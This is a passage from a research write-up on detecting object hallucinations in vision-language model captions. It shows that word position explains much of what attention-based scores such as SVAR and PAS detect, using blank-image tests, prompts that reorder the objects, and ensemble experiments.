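| Contextual Lens | 0.732 | 0.434 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.762 | 0.481 |
| GLSim | 0.795 | 0.493 |
| PAS | 0.812 | 0.487 |
| SVAR | 0.813 | 0.504 |
| Word position | 0.797 | 0.455 |
| Word position divided by caption length | 0.805 | 0.490 |

A word's position helps detect hallucinations because VLMs tend to hallucinate later in a caption. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model may infer objects from those it has already mentioned, such as a fork from a plate. It may also describe large, obvious objects first and leave the small ones, which are harder to recognise, until later.

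The averages combine older and newer models, on which the results differ. On the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP, which all use the language model Vicuna, position has an average AUROC of 0.850 and SVAR has 0.837. On the newer Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, the averages fall to 0.744 for position and 0.788 for SVAR. The gap on these three is larger in AUPRC, where position scores 0.34 and SVAR 0.44. SVAR therefore provides information beyond position on the newer models, but there is no sign of this on the older ones.

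Word position was at least as strong a baseline on the next versions of two of these models. It reached 0.783 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the best internal score reached 0.797, and 0.763 on InternVL3.5-8B, where the best reached 0.783. Position was weaker on different photographs, those in Objects365, where it averaged 0.660 over the original six models, compared with 0.714 for GLSim and 0.701 for SVAR.

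### Removing and replacing the earlier sentences

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR, PAS, GLSim and Contextual Lens all had rank correlations of at least 0.70 with word position. This doesn't prove that they rely on position, because any good detector will give higher scores to later words if hallucinations occur late in captions.

To find out, Chen and colleagues edited the captions and recalculated the scores. They used objects from the fifth sentence onwards and made two changes:

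- Removal. They deleted all the complete sentences before the one with the object. This moves the object to an earlier position, but also removes the information in those sentences.
- Replacement. They swapped the same sentences for generic ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes most of the information but leaves the object at about the same position.

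If removal lowers a score by 1.0 and replacement lowers it by 0.1, the change in position accounts for about 90% of the fall. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 98% of the fall in PAS, 93% in SVAR, 67% in GLSim and 20% in Contextual Lens. Internal Confidence did not change, because it is computed only from the image tokens, which the decoder processes before the caption.

Arithmetic may partly explain how PAS and SVAR behave. The attention weights in each head add up to 1, so each new caption token can take attention away from the image. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 576 image tokens, 50 prompt tokens and the caption so far. After 10 caption tokens, the image receives 91% of the attention and the caption 2%. After 100, the image receives 79% and the caption 14%. The later word would then look more suspicious on both scores, whatever it was.

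Token probabilities changed in the opposite direction. When Chen and colleagues removed the earlier sentences, the objects scored as more likely to be hallucinated under negative log-likelihood, probably because a word is harder to predict without the text before it.

The exact percentages depend on the replacement sentences, which still contain some information and sometimes repeat. Scores from the newer VLMs showed less direct dependence on position, although SVAR and PAS were still the most dependent.

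### Scoring a caption against a blank image

If a score relies on what the image shows, it should stop working when the image is blank. Chen and colleagues kept each caption and its labels, replaced the photograph with a plain grey image and recalculated the scores. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, negative log-likelihood, entropy and Internal Confidence dropped to chance or below. Contextual Lens and GLSim were slightly above chance, and SVAR and PAS hardly changed.

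This result is possible because SVAR only sums the attention that the image tokens receive, and a grey image has as many tokens as a photograph.

This also varied by model. SVAR did worse with the grey image on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, as did PAS on InternVL2, so the same score can depend on the image in one VLM but not in another. An operator using one of these scores should run the blank-image test on their own model. They should repeat it for newer versions of the model, because SVAR responded less to the image on Qwen3.5-9B than on Qwen3-VL.

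Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations by their likely source. If the model still predicted the same false object without the photograph, they attributed the hallucination to language. They put the rest, which depended on the photograph to some extent, in a separate group.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal scores beat the token probabilities at detecting language-based hallucinations, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. This makes sense, because a model can be very confident in a word that the preceding text makes likely. Word position alone also beat the probabilities on some of the models. But for image-dependent hallucinations, token probabilities matched the best internal score on LLaVA-1.5-13B and beat all five on Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.

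The second group may include predictions that changed for reasons unrelated to vision, because a grey image is unlike anything the model normally receives. This problem doesn't affect the advantage on language-based hallucinations, because those predictions stayed the same with the grey image.

### Asking for the small objects first

Position is a useful signal only when the model describes objects in the usual order. Chen and colleagues changed the order by asking the VLMs to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, then the most prominent ones. A blind user might ask for this to learn about details they would otherwise miss. To make the comparison fair, they scored only the objects that appeared in both the new and original captions.

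With this prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier in its captions. SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, behind Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim. Word position did no better than token probabilities. SVAR and PAS also lost much of their advantage on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but less on the other three models.

A prompt that asked for the most obvious objects first had the opposite effect. With that prompt, position divided by caption length averaged an AUROC of 0.818, the highest of any score and just ahead of PAS at 0.817. A detector's ranking can therefore depend on how the user words the caption request. An operator could check for this by comparing right and wrong words at similar positions.

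### Combining the scores

Scores that make different mistakes can be more useful together. Chen and colleagues trained logistic regression on captions of 5,000 other MSCOCO images, starting with word position and then adding the scores that depend most on it. The next table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Scores in the ensemble | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| Position, SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
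| The above, Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| The above and Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| The above, negative log-likelihood and entropy | 0.71 |

The full ensemble also raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89. SVAR and PAS are the best single scores on average, but they add only 0.02 in AUPRC once the ensemble includes position. Token probabilities are the weakest, yet they add 0.05 even though they are added last. SVAR and PAS contribute much more on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. On Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, the scores added after Contextual Lens and GLSim make little difference.

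The ensemble needs no repeated sampling because all its scores come from the original generation, but it does need labelled captions for training, so it is in effect a small probe. It also uses word position as an input, and Chen and colleagues trained and tested it on captions with the usual order of objects, so it may do worse when a prompt changes that order.

In a separate experiment, one VLM scored captions written by another. Whichever model had written the captions, GLSim did worst when Qwen3-VL scored them, and Contextual Lens did worst when Gemma 4 did. On Gemma 4's own captions, Contextual Lens had an AUROC of only 0.54. Chen and colleagues take this pattern as tentative evidence that poor results come from the scoring model's internal states rather than from how the captions are written.

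### What applies to other models and to short answers

The study covers object words in captions, with open VLMs of up to 13 billion parameters. It does not test false attributes or relations, and larger models may hallucinate at different rates.

CHAIR also mislabels some words because it doesn't take their context into account, so Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to remove words that did not refer to objects in the image. This removed 10% to 15% of the objects for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4 but didn't change the pattern of results. Sampling the captions at temperature 1 with three random seeds didn't change the pattern either.

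Short answers remove the position shortcut, because a one-word answer always starts at the same place. But PAS is useless for that word, because there are no earlier answer tokens to sum over and the score is always 0. SVAR can still vary, but its results on captions give little evidence of how well it would perform without help from position. Chen and colleagues expect both scores to be less useful for multiple-choice questions and short answers, though they did not test this.

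Internal Confidence does not depend on word position, so it is a better candidate for answers that name an object. It is harder to apply to "yes", "three" or "on the left", because there may be no single part of the image that predicts these words. For "Is there an umbrella?", a detector could check whether any image token predicts "umbrella", and flag a "yes" if none does. Token probabilities and evidential conflict can be used without this change, and both evidential studies used short or multiple-choice answers.

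The two checks on detectors also work for short answers. An operator can rescore the answers with a blank image, and can replace word position with a baseline that uses only information about the question, such as its subject area.
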